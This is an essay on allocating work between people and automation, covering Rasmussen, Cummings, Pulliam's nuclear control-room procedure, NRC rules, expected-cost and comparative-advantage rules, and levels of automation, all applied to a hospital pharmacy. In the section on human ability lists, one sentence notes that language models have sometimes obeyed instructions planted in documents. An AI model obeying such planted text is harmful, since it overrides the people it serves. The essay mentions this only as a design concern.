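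Rasmussen introduced the levels to help researchers decide where they needed separate models of human performance. The levels describe how somebody does a task, so the same task can sit at different levels for different people. He noted that the boundary between skill and rule depends on training and attention. Equipment also affects the level, and Rasmussen and Vicente, in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, recommended that an interface should never force people to think at a higher level than the task demands. It is therefore somewhat odd to assign a level to a task and use it to choose who should do the task.

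### Cummings's advice on who should do what

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) used the levels for this purpose. After more than a decade of trying to get engineers to think about people early in design, she wanted a framework that would help them ask the right questions. She added expertise as a fourth kind of behaviour, above knowledge, and considered uncertainty as well as the kind of behaviour. Uncertainty may come from outside a system, as when birds are near an airport, or from inside it, as when ice blocks an aircraft's speed sensors.

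In her scheme, skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, provided sensors reliably report the state of things and any errors. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if people have established and tested the rules. In knowledge-based tasks, automation can help to organise, filter and combine data. For tasks that require expertise, human reasoning is superior, though automation can assist as a teammate.

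Her reasons are mostly practical. People struggle to concentrate for more than twenty or thirty minutes and take about half a second to react, so an autopilot holds a course better than a pilot does. A route planner finds the quickest road but may lack data about an accident blocking it, so she thought rule-based work suited collaboration between people and computers. Her example of knowledge-based behaviour was the 2009 landing of a US Airways jet on the Hudson River. After the engines failed, the captain had to choose between the river and a nearby airport, while the computers calculated the ideal gliding speed and kept the aircraft trimmed. In her view, expertise comes only from using knowledge under very different conditions, so a pilot with thousands of uneventful hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same period.

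Some of her examples do not follow the order of the levels. Following a traffic officer's gestures takes most drivers little thought, yet she called it extremely difficult for a driverless car, because computer vision handled uncertainty poorly. Surgical robots still needed a surgeon at the controls for a similar reason. In these cases, the quality of the sensors is a better predictor of what engineers could automate than the level of thinking is.

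### The prescription under each scheme

The table shows one plausible way to classify the pharmacy example using Berliner's verbs, Miller's processes and O*NET's abilities. It assumes that the hospital requires a named pharmacist to approve each order.

| Step | Behaviour | Processes | Abilities | Task properties | Rasmussen's level | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | Reads (perceptual) | Scanning, identifying cues | Near vision, written comprehension | Typed or handwritten, complete or not | Skill or rule, with practice | Automate, if the input is reliable and errors show up |
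| Compare dose and interactions | Compares, calculates (mediational) | Interpretation, memory | Number facility, deductive reasoning | Number of other medicines, published limits | Rule | Possible candidate for automation |
| Judge unusual cases | Analyses, chooses (mediational) | Decision making, problem solving | Problem sensitivity, inductive reasoning | Missing or conflicting information | Knowledge, unless the case is familiar | Human, with automated help |
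| Authorise release | Presses (motor) or informs (communication) | Physical response, perhaps a decision | Hardly any | Hard to reverse, needs a named pharmacist | Skill or rule | Automate, if taken literally |

The schemes give the most similar results for comparing a dose with a limit. This task follows known rules and uses numbers that a computer can look up, so most analysts would consider automating it. But Berliner's categories are too coarse to help, because both this comparison and deciding what to do about a strange order count as mediational.

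Reading the order looks like the easiest step, and an experienced pharmacist does it with hardly any conscious effort. But it lacks reliable feedback, which Cummings requires of a task before automating it. A driver can see at once that she has drifted out of her lane, but when a pharmacist or program misreads the name of a medicine, there may be no sign of the mistake until a later check or until the patient falls ill. The effort a step takes, which is roughly what Rasmussen's level measures, is therefore a poor guide to whether mistakes will be noticed.

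Rasmussen and Cummings disagree about experience, as the unusual case shows. For Rasmussen, practice moves work from explicit reasoning towards rules and then skill. Cummings treats the experienced person's quick intuition as the highest kind of behaviour. If a pharmacist with thirty years' experience sees at a glance that a morphine order is wrong, Rasmussen would probably classify this as recognition leading to a rule, and Cummings as expertise. Under Cummings's advice, rule-based work may be suitable for automation, while work that needs expertise should stay with a person. The conflict arises because expertise describes the pharmacist rather than the order. A newly qualified colleague might reach the same answer slowly, by doing a calculation and calling the ward.

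Authorising release is the hardest step to describe by its demands. It makes the pharmacist responsible for the outcome, but it requires almost no ability beyond pressing a button, so a designer who looked only at abilities would readily hand it over. The analyst can record this responsibility only in the column of task properties, and only by thinking to include it. The three conditions in *Human Tool* (capability, authority and information) handle the step better because they treat authority as a separate demand.

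### Agreement, completeness and prediction

Two competent analysts who describe the same task should get similar results. There is little evidence on the quality of hierarchical task analyses, and it is not very encouraging. Annett reports an experiment by Patrick, Gregov and Halliday, who taught students the main features of the method and had them analyse painting a door or making a cup of tea. The students did poorly, especially at building a hierarchy, and better training helped but did not remove the problem. A survey of thirty analyses in the defence industry found that only half specified a stopping rule. Annett adds that analysts rarely if ever report whether the changes they recommended worked, which he considers the real test of an analysis.

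Theologus and Fleishman (1971) tested ability ratings more directly. In *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, they asked nine male university students to rate descriptions of 38 laboratory tests on 37 ability scales. The tests came from a 1954 experiment with 400 people, so the researchers already had factor loadings and could check the ratings against them for eight abilities. They measured agreement among the judges by estimating how well their average ratings would match those of another nine judges. The coefficient was .64 for wrist-finger speed, between .75 and .78 for finger dexterity, manual dexterity, arm-hand steadiness and control precision, and practically zero for reaction time, choice reaction time and speed of limb movement.

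Agreement did not guarantee accuracy. The students agreed well about control precision, but they put two posture tests joint second on it, when those tests ranked in the bottom half by their loadings. Individual judges didn't agree about reaction time, yet their average ratings correctly put the two pure reaction-time tests at the top. They also gave fairly high ratings to 17 other tests that were only weakly related to the ability. Theologus and Fleishman called such cases false positives and considered them the main source of error. The mistake is understandable, since almost any timed test seems to need quick reactions, but a designer who made it would demand abilities the work does not need and might reject a suitable candidate.

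Raters who know the work may do better. Weissmuller and Hand (1994) had experts rate the importance of 28 abilities in eight US Air Force specialties and found high agreement. Expertise may not be the only reason, since the experts rated whole occupations rather than short descriptions of unfamiliar tests. O*NET uses trained analysts to rate abilities, and *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2025) examines their agreement and reliability for the latest cycle. Cummings reports no test of whether engineers who use her scheme classify tasks the same way. She says its categories blend into one another, so some disagreement is likely.

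The lists are more complete in some domains than in others. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) concluded that O*NET's abilities reflect a long history of psychological research, while many of its separate "skills" lack a comparable basis. *The O*NET content model* is more critical of the database as a whole, praising its scope and large samples of workers but finding significant gaps, duplication and often vague ideas. The more serious gap for allocation, as the pharmacy example shows, is that even a perfect list of abilities would omit access to information and authority to act, because these are not abilities.

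The best evidence that ratings can predict performance also comes from the 1971 study. On 27 of the tests, ratings on three scales together had a correlation of .64 with performance, after a correction for the small sample. That accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation, which is impressive given that the raters were nine untrained students. But the study measured performance as the average number of units people completed per second, such as taps on a plate or pins placed in holes, and higher ratings went with fewer units. So the ratings mainly showed that fiddly tests take longer. They did not predict who would do a given test well, or whether a person or a machine would. The researchers also chose which scales to use after seeing the ratings, and said the result needed to be repeated on new data.

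Writing down a task's demands, in whatever vocabulary, can improve its allocation even if the description is imperfect. For a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, *A decision model for cognitive task allocation*, Papantonopoulos had one group of people use a structured model to divide factory production scheduling between a person and a computer. They broke each function into cognitive processes and set criteria for each process, such as speed and validity, before comparing the candidates. This group was better at identifying what the functions required, and less biased in its decisions, than a group without the model.

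### Whether human ability lists fit AI

There are several reasons to doubt that lists of human abilities can be used to rate humans and machines on the same scales, although that prospect makes them attractive to anyone assessing AI.

Factor analysis finds abilities through differences between people, so it cannot detect an ability that everyone tested has to the same degree. Practically every pharmacist can tell an instruction from her manager apart from a sentence in a patient's notes that reads like one, so no test of pharmacists would reveal this as a separate ability. Language models have sometimes obeyed instructions planted in a document, so for them making this distinction is an important demand of the task. The same goes for not inventing a dose when the record has none. According to the National Research Council, earlier ability taxonomies used descriptors that researchers could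 measure in all individuals. That is sensible for comparing workers with one another, but it leaves out abilities that people share and machines may lack.

The scales also assume that the task will be done the way a person would do it. A person adjusting a dose needs some facility with numbers, and a person looking for interactions needs a good memory or the patience to search. A conventional program needs a formula and an up-to-date database. A "high" rating on memorisation therefore describes how demanding the pharmacist's method is, which the program doesn't use. O*NET's physical, psychomotor and sensory groups make up 31 of its 52 abilities, and many of these don't apply to a language model without a body, although they might help describe work for a robot.

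The most important difference is that a test score supports fewer inferences about an AI model than about a person. If a person does well on several tests of deductive reasoning, an employer can reasonably expect her to do well on another, because scores on those tests have correlated across many other people. Nobody can assume that the same scores correlate across AI models, or that a model which reasons well about drug interactions will notice that the patient's weight is in pounds. Human data can't settle whether they do. Researchers could find out by testing many models on many tasks, and some have begun to build demand scales for AI. Until then, the ability lists are still useful to a designer for describing the human candidate and for suggesting what to test in the machine.

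### Whether "knowledge-based" still means human

Cummings wrote in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning, and especially true expertise, were beyond computers "for now". She gave three main reasons. Algorithms could consider only the variables their designers had thought of. Nobody knew how to reproduce intuition. Machine learning relied on examples that people had labelled, and learning from unlabelled data was still immature. A celebrated program that learned from unlabelled images had reached an accuracy of 15.8 per cent.

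This no longer holds as a general claim. Experts have no stored rule for solving a problem they have failed to solve for years, so the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture closely fits Rasmussen's description of knowledge-based work. AI systems have also matched or beaten experts at forecasting and at choosing research experiments. Both involve a great deal of uncertainty, Cummings's other ingredient, even if mathematics arguably involves little.

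Her questions about uncertainty have lasted better than her ranking of behaviours. She told engineers to ask whether their sensors supply all the data needed, how reliable those data are, and whether a person could make up for what is missing. In the pharmacy, these questions help identify the difficult part of the morphine order, which is that patient data may be missing. A model may assess opioid tolerance as well as any pharmacist, but that won't help if the patient's long history of taking opioids is in another hospital's records. The pharmacist can ring the ward and ask. Software connected to the ward could send the same question, provided that it detects that the history is missing and the nurse answers.

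This changes what a designer should test. If a hospital compared a model with its pharmacists on past unusual orders and gave both the same records, it would learn which reasons better from those records. To learn which should handle the next unusual order, it would need a second comparison in which both could make enquiries.

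## Rules for turning a comparison into a decision

A hospital that has tested its pharmacists and a model on the same orders still needs a rule for acting on the results. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three traditional rules that William Rouse distinguished in 1991. Under comparison allocation, each function goes to the human or the machine, whichever is more capable of it, which is how people usually read the Fitts list. Under leftover allocation, designers automate everything they can and people get the rest. Under economic allocation, a person gets the function if automating it would cost more than employing someone.

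Leftover and economic allocation ignore what people are like, so operators may be unsure which functions they are responsible for and may dislike the resulting job. Comparison allocation does consider ability, but it needs data on ability in the particular setting, which designers mostly lack. The rules also don't cover cases where the law already determines who does the work, or where both humans and machines do it badly. A 1983 procedure for nuclear control rooms by Pulliam and colleagues covers both cases.

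### Mandatory assignments first

A small team of engineers and human factors designers considers one function at a time. The chair, normally an experienced engineering psychologist, makes the final decision and need not follow the majority. Pulliam and colleagues expected each function to take only a few minutes, because the result is a hypothesis that a team will test later.

The team first asks whether automation is mandatory. It is mandatory if the working conditions would harm a person, if the function demands speed or analysis beyond human ability, or if a regulation or safety policy requires a machine. The engineers then judge whether they could build a reliable enough machine in time and at a reasonable cost. If they could, the team assigns the whole function to the machine. If not, the team has to divide the function differently, redefine it or find another engineering solution.

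The team next asks whether a person is mandatory because a law or labour agreement requires one, automation is infeasible, or people need to keep control of basic policy, such as whether the plant runs at all. The human factors designers then confirm that a person could do the work. In the pharmacy, authorising release would go to a person at this point because the hospital requires a named pharmacist to approve each order.

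As written, the procedure can miss a clash between two mandates. Suppose the law requires a person to perform an action that has to happen within half a second. The team would find that no person is fast enough, confirm that a machine is feasible, and allocate the function to the machine before considering the law. Pulliam and colleagues allow teams to change the order as long as they complete every step, so it would be safer to check for both mandates before allocating anything.

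The grounds for a mandatory assignment can also go out of date. Price and Pulliam outlined the method earlier in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, where they suggested that human control may be mandatory for detecting patterns or trends. A team that followed this today would reserve for people a good deal of work that software does better, without comparing the two. The 1983 list has lasted better because its only ground that depends on the state of technology is infeasibility, which the team has to judge afresh each time.

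### The space of human and machine performance

If neither candidate is mandatory, the team compares them. People sometimes do this on a single scale, as though any work that humans do badly must suit a machine. Pulliam and colleagues point out that both are very good at sorting objects by size at low speed, and that neither was well suited to weighing several competing values. Each function therefore needs two estimates, which the team can plot as a point, with human performance on the horizontal axis and machine performance on the vertical one. The resulting space has these regions:

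| Region | Expected performance | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| $U_h$, human unacceptable | People fall below the minimum | Gives the function to a machine |
| $U_a$, automation unacceptable | Machines fall below the minimum | Gives it to a person by default |
| $U_{ah}$, both unacceptable | Both fall below the minimum | Redesigns the function, or keeps it only as a last resort |
| $P_a$, automation preferred | Both acceptable, machine substantially better | Normally gives it to a machine |
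| $P_h$, human preferred | Both acceptable, person substantially better | Normally gives it to a person |
| $P_{ha}$, no strong preference | Both acceptable, little between them | Decides on other grounds, such as cost or workers' preferences |

The advantage of rating the human and the machine on separate dimensions is clearest when they tie. Every tie scores zero on a single "machine minus human" scale, but the right decision depends on how well they would both do the work. If both would do it excellently, the designer can choose either, and if both would do it dangerously, she should redesign the system. Pulliam and colleagues put flying early aircraft in the second group.

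The matrix has no numbers for its axes or for the boundaries between regions, because each axis combines many variables that are hard to measure. Two teams could therefore agree about how well people and machines would perform and still put the function in different regions. The matrix is more useful for identifying what a team disagrees about than for settling the disagreement.

The regions also combine how well a machine can perform a function with whether it is allowed to. A function that the law reserves for people belongs in $U_a$, even if a machine would do it perfectly. A team that recorded only the region would not know later whether to reconsider the function when the machines improved or when the law changed. This is a good argument for following Pulliam and colleagues, who told teams to record their reasons with each allocation.

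### Filling out the human job

If no candidate is clearly better at a whole function, the team can split it into steps such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and responding, and assign each step separately. A machine might detect readings outside their limits while the operator decides what to do.

The team then looks for what Pulliam and colleagues call utilitarian tasks. These are tasks that either a person or a machine could do well, but that go to the operators because they are already in the control room and on the payroll. The operators should have time for the work, and it should not be trivial, demeaning or too difficult. This saves money on automation and may make the job more satisfying.

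It also helps operators keep track of the plant. An operator relies on a mental model, her memory of how the plant is built, how it usually behaves and what state it was last in. Automation can leave that model out of date. Suppose a small leak begins in a system where an automatic controller keeps the coolant at a set level. The controller replaces the lost coolant from the reserves, and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. She then responds first by calling for more coolant from the reserves, not realising they are empty.

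The team reviews the functions it has given to machines and returns some to the crew if the crew would otherwise lose touch with the plant. This can overrule the comparison of abilities, because the whole system may work better with a person doing a function even when a machine is better at that function considered alone. Pulliam and colleagues thought that operators learn less from watching than from acting, so they wanted designs that required people to use the information, not just displays that presented it well.

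The team can assign any remaining function to either a human or a machine based on other factors, such as relative cost, consistency with earlier designs, and the preferences of the crew, managers or designers. Cost has little influence before this step unless it makes automation infeasible. Finally, the team specifies what automatic help each human function needs, what happens if the operator fails to act, and how people can intervene in each automated function.

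### Testing the provisional allocation

The team members accept their best first judgements when they make the first allocation, but when they test it, they reject any function unless they are reasonably certain that its allocation is good.

The team applies six tests. It first checks whether operators can meet the demands of sensing, deciding and responding, for each function separately and then for all of them together in each state of the plant. It then considers the whole person, including the effects of heat, noise, stress and shift length. The remaining tests cover cost, job satisfaction, whether staffing and training are adequate, and whether operators will have enough information to maintain their mental models. If a test fails, the team returns to the allocation, the engineering design, the staffing and training plans, or the original division into functions.

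The cost test includes the observation that when a project runs short of money, managers tend to cut training and simulators before hardware. If a sound allocation assumed highly trained operators, it can become a bad one without anyone revisiting it, because the plant opens with a crew that never received the training.

There is little evidence on whether the procedure produces better plants. Pulliam and colleagues demonstrated a version of the tests on the ventilation system of "Grand Tower No. 2", a hypothetical plant assembled from parts of real American designs. This showed that a team can work through the tests, but a hypothetical plant has no operating record against which to check the allocation decisions. They were modest about their work, calling allocation an "intractable problem" that gets worse as systems grow more complex.

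### What nuclear regulators require

The NRC's 2012 guide for reviewers lists the 1983 report among its sources but does not prescribe that report's procedure. It asks applicants to use a structured, documented method, to give a technical basis for every allocation, and to keep the analysis up to date until the plant closes. The basis can be as simple as good experience with the same allocation in an earlier plant. Short response times, frequent repetition and a need for very precise control favour automation. A function should go to people if it needs human knowledge and judgement, if they must stay involved so that they can take over if needed, or if they would otherwise be bored.

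The guide has a more exact rule for the human actions that matter most to safety. The applicant estimates how much time the operators would have for the action and how much they would need. If they have twenty minutes and need twelve (invented figures), the action can stay with them. The time needed must include diagnosing the problem and calling in any extra staff, and the estimate can assume only those alarms, displays and controls that would still work in the accident. This rule gives a fairly clear answer because both quantities are in minutes, whereas few other comparisons in function allocation share a unit.

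A newer rule makes function allocation a legal requirement for some nuclear plants. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as an optional route to a licence, alongside the older ones, for new and existing reactor technologies. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* says it took effect on 29 April 2026.

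The rule appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires applicants to submit a function allocation that describes how safety functions will be divided among human action, automation, active safety features (those that need power or a signal to work, such as pumps), passive safety features and inherent characteristics. *Design requirements* also requires applicants to use the same analysis in designing the plant.

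Neither section tells the applicant how to choose among the five. This gap is hard to fill because *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, which NRC staff published a few months before the rule, found that the qualitative frameworks had no clear way to handle such a mixture. A designer can compare an operator with a control program on speed or accuracy, but it is less obvious how to compare either with a nuclear reaction's tendency to slow as it heats up.

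The rule settles one assignment in advance by requiring that licensed operators be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are stationed, even at plants designed to limit the consequences of an accident without their help. This resembles the on/off control that Pulliam and colleagues had reserved for people.

### Able to do each task but not all of them

Assigning functions one at a time can leave someone with an impossible job. In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett address this by listing requirements that any allocation should meet, without claiming to find the best one. They use "agent" for a person or an automated system.

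1. Each agent can perform every function it receives.
2. Each agent can perform its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The agents can coordinate with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The allocation suits the way the work changes over time.
5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately, preferably early.

An assignment can meet the first requirement and fail the second, because a person may have time for each duty but not for all of them together. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a busy hour a pharmacist checks 24 orders at two minutes each, takes eight calls from the wards at three minutes each, and deals with twelve software alerts at a minute each. These duties take 48, 24 and 12 minutes, or 84 minutes in total. An average over the whole day might hide the problem, because a quiet afternoon lowers the average without helping the patients who needed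 their medicines at ten in the morning.

Pulliam and colleagues similarly expected that reviewers of existing control rooms would find few obviously dangerous allocations, and that most safety problems would come from many poor ones adding up.

The third requirement matters because dividing work between people and machines creates new tasks. If an air traffic controller changes an aircraft's route, the pilots may have to reprogram the automatic flight system while they answer the controller and look for new charts. A list of functions drawn up before the designers decided to automate would not include the reprogramming, so a comparison based on that list would underestimate the pilots' workload. People who remain responsible for a machine's actions also have to monitor it.

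Functions can interfere with each other even if nobody is overloaded. When a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch and an automatic throttle controls its speed, a change in speed also affects the pitch, and the pilot has to compensate. Feigh and Pritchett argue that designers may discover such effects only by simulating the work as it unfolds or by watching real operations.

A fixed assignment can also fail because the best choice changes during the task. Inagaki considers two functions in an airliner, controlling its course over the ground and its altitude. Pilots usually do both during take-off, often hand both to the automation in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Assigning each function permanently would allow four arrangements, none of them practical. A rule for such work has to specify when control switches as well as who has it.

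### Putting a price on errors

Pulliam and colleagues thought the quantities in their matrix were hard to measure. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a numerical rule for the narrower job of detecting failures. The rule is based on expected value, the average result when each outcome is weighted by its probability. The analyst needs to know how often each candidate misses a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. The analyst also needs the probability of a failure and the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions, which are the same whether a human or a machine does the work.

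If correct decisions cost nothing, a simple version of the expected loss is

$$L = p\,m\,C_m + (1-p)\,f\,C_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of a failure, $m$ is the chance of missing one, $f$ is the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, and $C_m$ and $C_f$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The candidate with the smaller $L$ gets the job. When failures are rare, false alarms can matter more than people expect. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real failure, and missing it costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm. One extra percentage point of false alarms then does as much harm as about ten extra percentage points of misses.

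The pharmacy example shows how to use such a rule to choose between a person, a machine and a combination of the two. These figures are invented and leave out false alarms. A missed error costs $2,000. The pharmacist costs $5 per order and lets an error through in 0.5% of orders. The machine costs $0.10 per order and lets an error through in 1%. The hospital can also pay $2 per order for a human check, in which a person reviews the machine's output before it takes effect.

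| Arrangement | Cost of the work | Expected cost of missed errors | Total per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | $5.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Machine alone | $0.10 | $20.00 | $20.10 |
| Machine, with a check that catches 70% of its errors | $2.10 | $6.00 | $8.10 |
| Machine, with a check that catches 20% of its errors | $2.10 | $16.00 | $18.10 |

If the check catches a share $c$ of the machine's errors, the total is $2.10 + 20(1-c)$ dollars, which is less than the pharmacist's $15 only if $c$ is above about 35.5%. A check that catches 20% lowers the machine's total from $20.10 to $18.10, but the hospital would still do better to leave the work with the pharmacist. The decision therefore depends heavily on $c$, which few organisations measure. It may also change over time, because people who seldom find a mistake tend to look less carefully.

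The cost of an error matters as much as how often one occurs. If a missed error cost less than $980, the machine alone would be cheaper than the pharmacist, despite making twice as many mistakes. If an error cost far more than $2,000, the cost of labour would hardly matter, and the check would have to catch nearly half the machine's errors to match the pharmacist's accuracy. The same hospital could therefore reasonably automate orders for skin cream and keep a pharmacist on orders for chemotherapy.

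A comparison that leaves out false alarms favours whichever arrangement raises more of them. If each false alarm costs $20 in staff time and the pharmacist raises none, the machine with the better check remains the better choice until it wrongly stops about 34.5% of orders. This margin is wide for this hospital, but would be much smaller if a false alarm delayed an urgent medicine.

Reliable inputs are hard to get because serious errors are rare. To tell an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a hospital would need to test each candidate on about 4,700 orders. It would also need an independent way to know which orders were wrong. An average can also obscure the worst outcomes. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. A hospital might, for example, reject any arrangement whose risk of a fatal error exceeds a fixed limit,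 however good its expected value.

### Where scarce human hours should go

So far each function has gone to whoever would do it better or more cheaply. That can be the wrong rule when time is short, because a person doing one task cannot do another in the same hour. Economists address this with comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo applied to trade between countries in 1817. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than somebody else would.

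Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine can do 100 dose checks or 20 unusual cases in an hour, and a pharmacist can do 20 dose checks or 10 unusual cases, all to the same standard. The machine is faster at both, but an unusual case takes it as long as five dose checks, while it takes the pharmacist only as long as two. If ten unusual cases arrive in an hour, the pharmacist should do them and leave the machine to do 100 dose checks. If the machine did the unusual cases instead, it would have time for only 50 dose checks, and the pharmacist would do 20, for a total of 70.

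This argument depends on machine time being scarce. If the hospital can buy more for a few cents, it can run a second copy and have all the work done without the pharmacist. Human hours are then worth using only where they add something to what the machine has already done, and they are best used where each hour avoids the most loss.

For example, suppose the machine does everything and a pharmacist reviews some of its work. In an hour she can review either 30 dose checks or six unusual cases. The machine gets 0.2% of the dose checks wrong, and each error costs $2,000. She catches half of those errors, so an hour of reviewing dose checks avoids an average loss of $60. The machine gets 4% of the unusual cases wrong, and each error costs $5,000. She catches 40% of those errors, so an hour of reviewing unusual cases avoids an average loss of $480. She should review the unusual cases, although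 she is slower at them and catches a smaller share of the mistakes. Her review would be useful even if the machine were more accurate than she is at both kinds of work, as long as she catches some of its errors.

An extra hour of checking prescriptions is usually worth less as the pharmacist works through the riskiest cases, so the hospital should move her to other work once that would avoid more loss. That work might not involve checking. For example, talking to patients about their medicines could prevent more harm than rechecking the machine's output, but a comparison limited to checking prescriptions would leave that option out.

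### How designers allocate work in practice

Designers have usually allocated tasks much less systematically than these rules suggest. Price and Pulliam searched US defence projects and found no systematic allocation, which they blamed on the lack of a recognised method. Most existing tools had never been made usable or required large amounts of reference data that nobody had collected. Most methods also worked better for physical control tasks than for the mental work that dominates nuclear and aerospace operations.

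Complaints about formal function allocation continued after detailed procedures appeared. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, recall that Robert Fuld had criticised it three years earlier as a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design, although major textbooks still recommended it. They were not surprised by his criticism, but they were concerned that nobody in the field had replied.

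The NRC staff reviewed the published methods more recently. They searched three databases with 64 terms and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. Screening the titles reduced these to 2,088, screening the abstracts to 638, and a first look at the full texts to 164. The final set of 123 includes items they found through the reference lists of other papers.

Over 39% of the 123 frameworks were clearly qualitative, meaning that they described ways of dividing the work that were not based on measurements. Nearly 25% were quantitative, often with a model or simulation of the work, and more frameworks used mixed methods than purely quantitative ones. Quantitative frameworks first appeared about five years after qualitative ones, but the staff found no significant relationship between the type of method and its date. Better computers and cheaper data had apparently not made measurement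 more common.

The percentages describe what researchers publish, which may differ from what designers do. The reviewers acknowledge that reports by manufacturers, government agencies and private companies are hard to obtain. To keep the screening manageable, they also set aside any search term that returned more than 1,000 results. This may have excluded relevant papers found under the most obvious terms, although the reviewers searched reference lists to try to recover them.

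The staff see simplified control-room simulators as a way to get more data. Because these simulators are cheap and easy to learn, researchers can test many allocations on large numbers of people who are not trained operators. The experiments concentrate on tasks that people do by practised skill or by following rules, since novices and operators perform those in much the same way. They provide much less evidence about events that have no written procedure, which is where designers most often want to keep a person in charge.

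## Dividing a task by stage and by level of automation

A designer who wants to keep a person in charge still has to specify what "in charge" means. A pharmacist who receives an unusual morphine order might decide what to do herself, approve a decision that software has made, or have ten seconds to stop the software from acting. A rule that only assigns tasks to "human" or "machine" can't distinguish these arrangements. Engineers describe them with levels of automation, a scale whose higher levels let the machine do or decide more without a person.

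### The ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on remote control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles, and the mechanical arms and sensors on them, from a distance. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. In the version that textbooks now use, the computer:

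1. gives no help, so the person makes every decision
2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead
7. acts, then tells the person
8. acts, and tells the person only if asked
9. acts, and tells the person only if it decides to
10. decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person

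The wording of the levels varies between versions. In the one on PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' encyclopaedia, a machine carries out the physical operation even at level 1, which makes sense for a robotic arm on the seabed. The difference at level 6 has more serious consequences. The textbook version lets a person veto an action before it happens, whereas *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, by NRC staff, describes a machine that acts, informs the operator, and leaves a set time to intervene. This hardly matters for a thermostat, but it does for a medicine that a nurse may give within minutes. There, the textbook version lets a person prevent a mistake, while the NRC version leaves them trying to correct it after the machine has acted.

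### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number for a whole system doesn't show which part of the task the machine does. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages that can each have their own level of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and they come from a simple model of how people sense, perceive, decide and respond.

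*Automation*, a chapter of a textbook on human–computer interaction (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), gives examples of each stage. In acquiring information, a machine with a low level of automation might turn a radar to follow a target, while one with a higher level might sort incoming signals by priority. In analysis, a machine at a low level extends a trend into the future, and one at a high level combines many sources into a summary that changes with the context. The example for decisions is a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. If it recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot may ignore, it is at level 4. If it takes control when the pilot fails to act, it is between levels 5 and 8, depending on how much time it allows and what it tells the pilot. The example of automated action is a photocopier that sorts, collates and staples.

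"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" distinguishes decision from analysis because a machine that makes decisions has to make assumptions about costs and values. A program that predicts how a dose of morphine will affect a patient's breathing is doing analysis, and a hospital can check its predictions against what happens. A program that recommends withholding the dose also weighs the danger of an overdose against the patient's pain, even if nobody wrote those weights down. The hospital can't show that the weights are right by showing that the predictions were accurate.

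The ten levels fit the decision stage best because they mostly describe options and approval. Vetoing a sensor reading, for example, has a less clear meaning. For the other stages, designers have to adapt the wording or use a range from low to high.

### Choosing the levels

The 2000 model comes with a design procedure, which Hornbæk and colleagues set out in six steps. The designer identifies which stages a machine could help with and picks a suitable level of automation for each. She then evaluates how those levels would affect human performance: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (trusting the machine so much that one stops checking it) and loss of skill. She changes the levels if necessary and arrives at a provisional design. Next she considers how reliable the automation is and the consequences of its errors, revises the levels if necessary, and settles the final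 design.

The pharmacy's four operations correspond fairly well to the four stages. Suppose the hospital's designer begins with software that reads each order, runs all the dose and interaction checks, settles any unusual case itself, and releases the medicine once a pharmacist approves. This design does poorly on the test of human performance at the decision stage. The pharmacist would see only settled cases, so she would know little about why an order had been unusual, and after a year or two she might be out of practice at judging one. The designer therefore lowers that stage to level 4, where the software suggests a course of action and the pharmacist decides.

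She then checks the software's reliability and finds that it reads typed orders very accurately but often misreads handwriting. She keeps a high level of automation for typed orders and has the pharmacist confirm the details of handwritten ones. This makes the system slightly more complicated, but a single level for reading orders would have been wrong for either the typed or the handwritten ones.

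Design A in the table is the result for typed orders. Design B has the same average level of automation. In both designs, a named pharmacist approves every order, as the hospital requires. The levels are invented, and they stretch the wording of the ten-level scale to cover all four stages.

| Stage | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire: read the order | 8: software reads it and shows the original only on request | 5: software reads it and uses the details once the pharmacist confirms them |
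| Analyse: compare dose and interactions | 7: software runs the checks and reports the results | 6: software chooses which limits to apply unless the pharmacist objects in time |
| Decide: judge unusual cases | 4: software suggests one course of action and the pharmacist decides | 8: software settles the case and explains only on request |
| Act: release the medicine | 5: software releases it if the pharmacist approves | 5: software releases it if the pharmacist approves |
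| Average | 6 | 6 |

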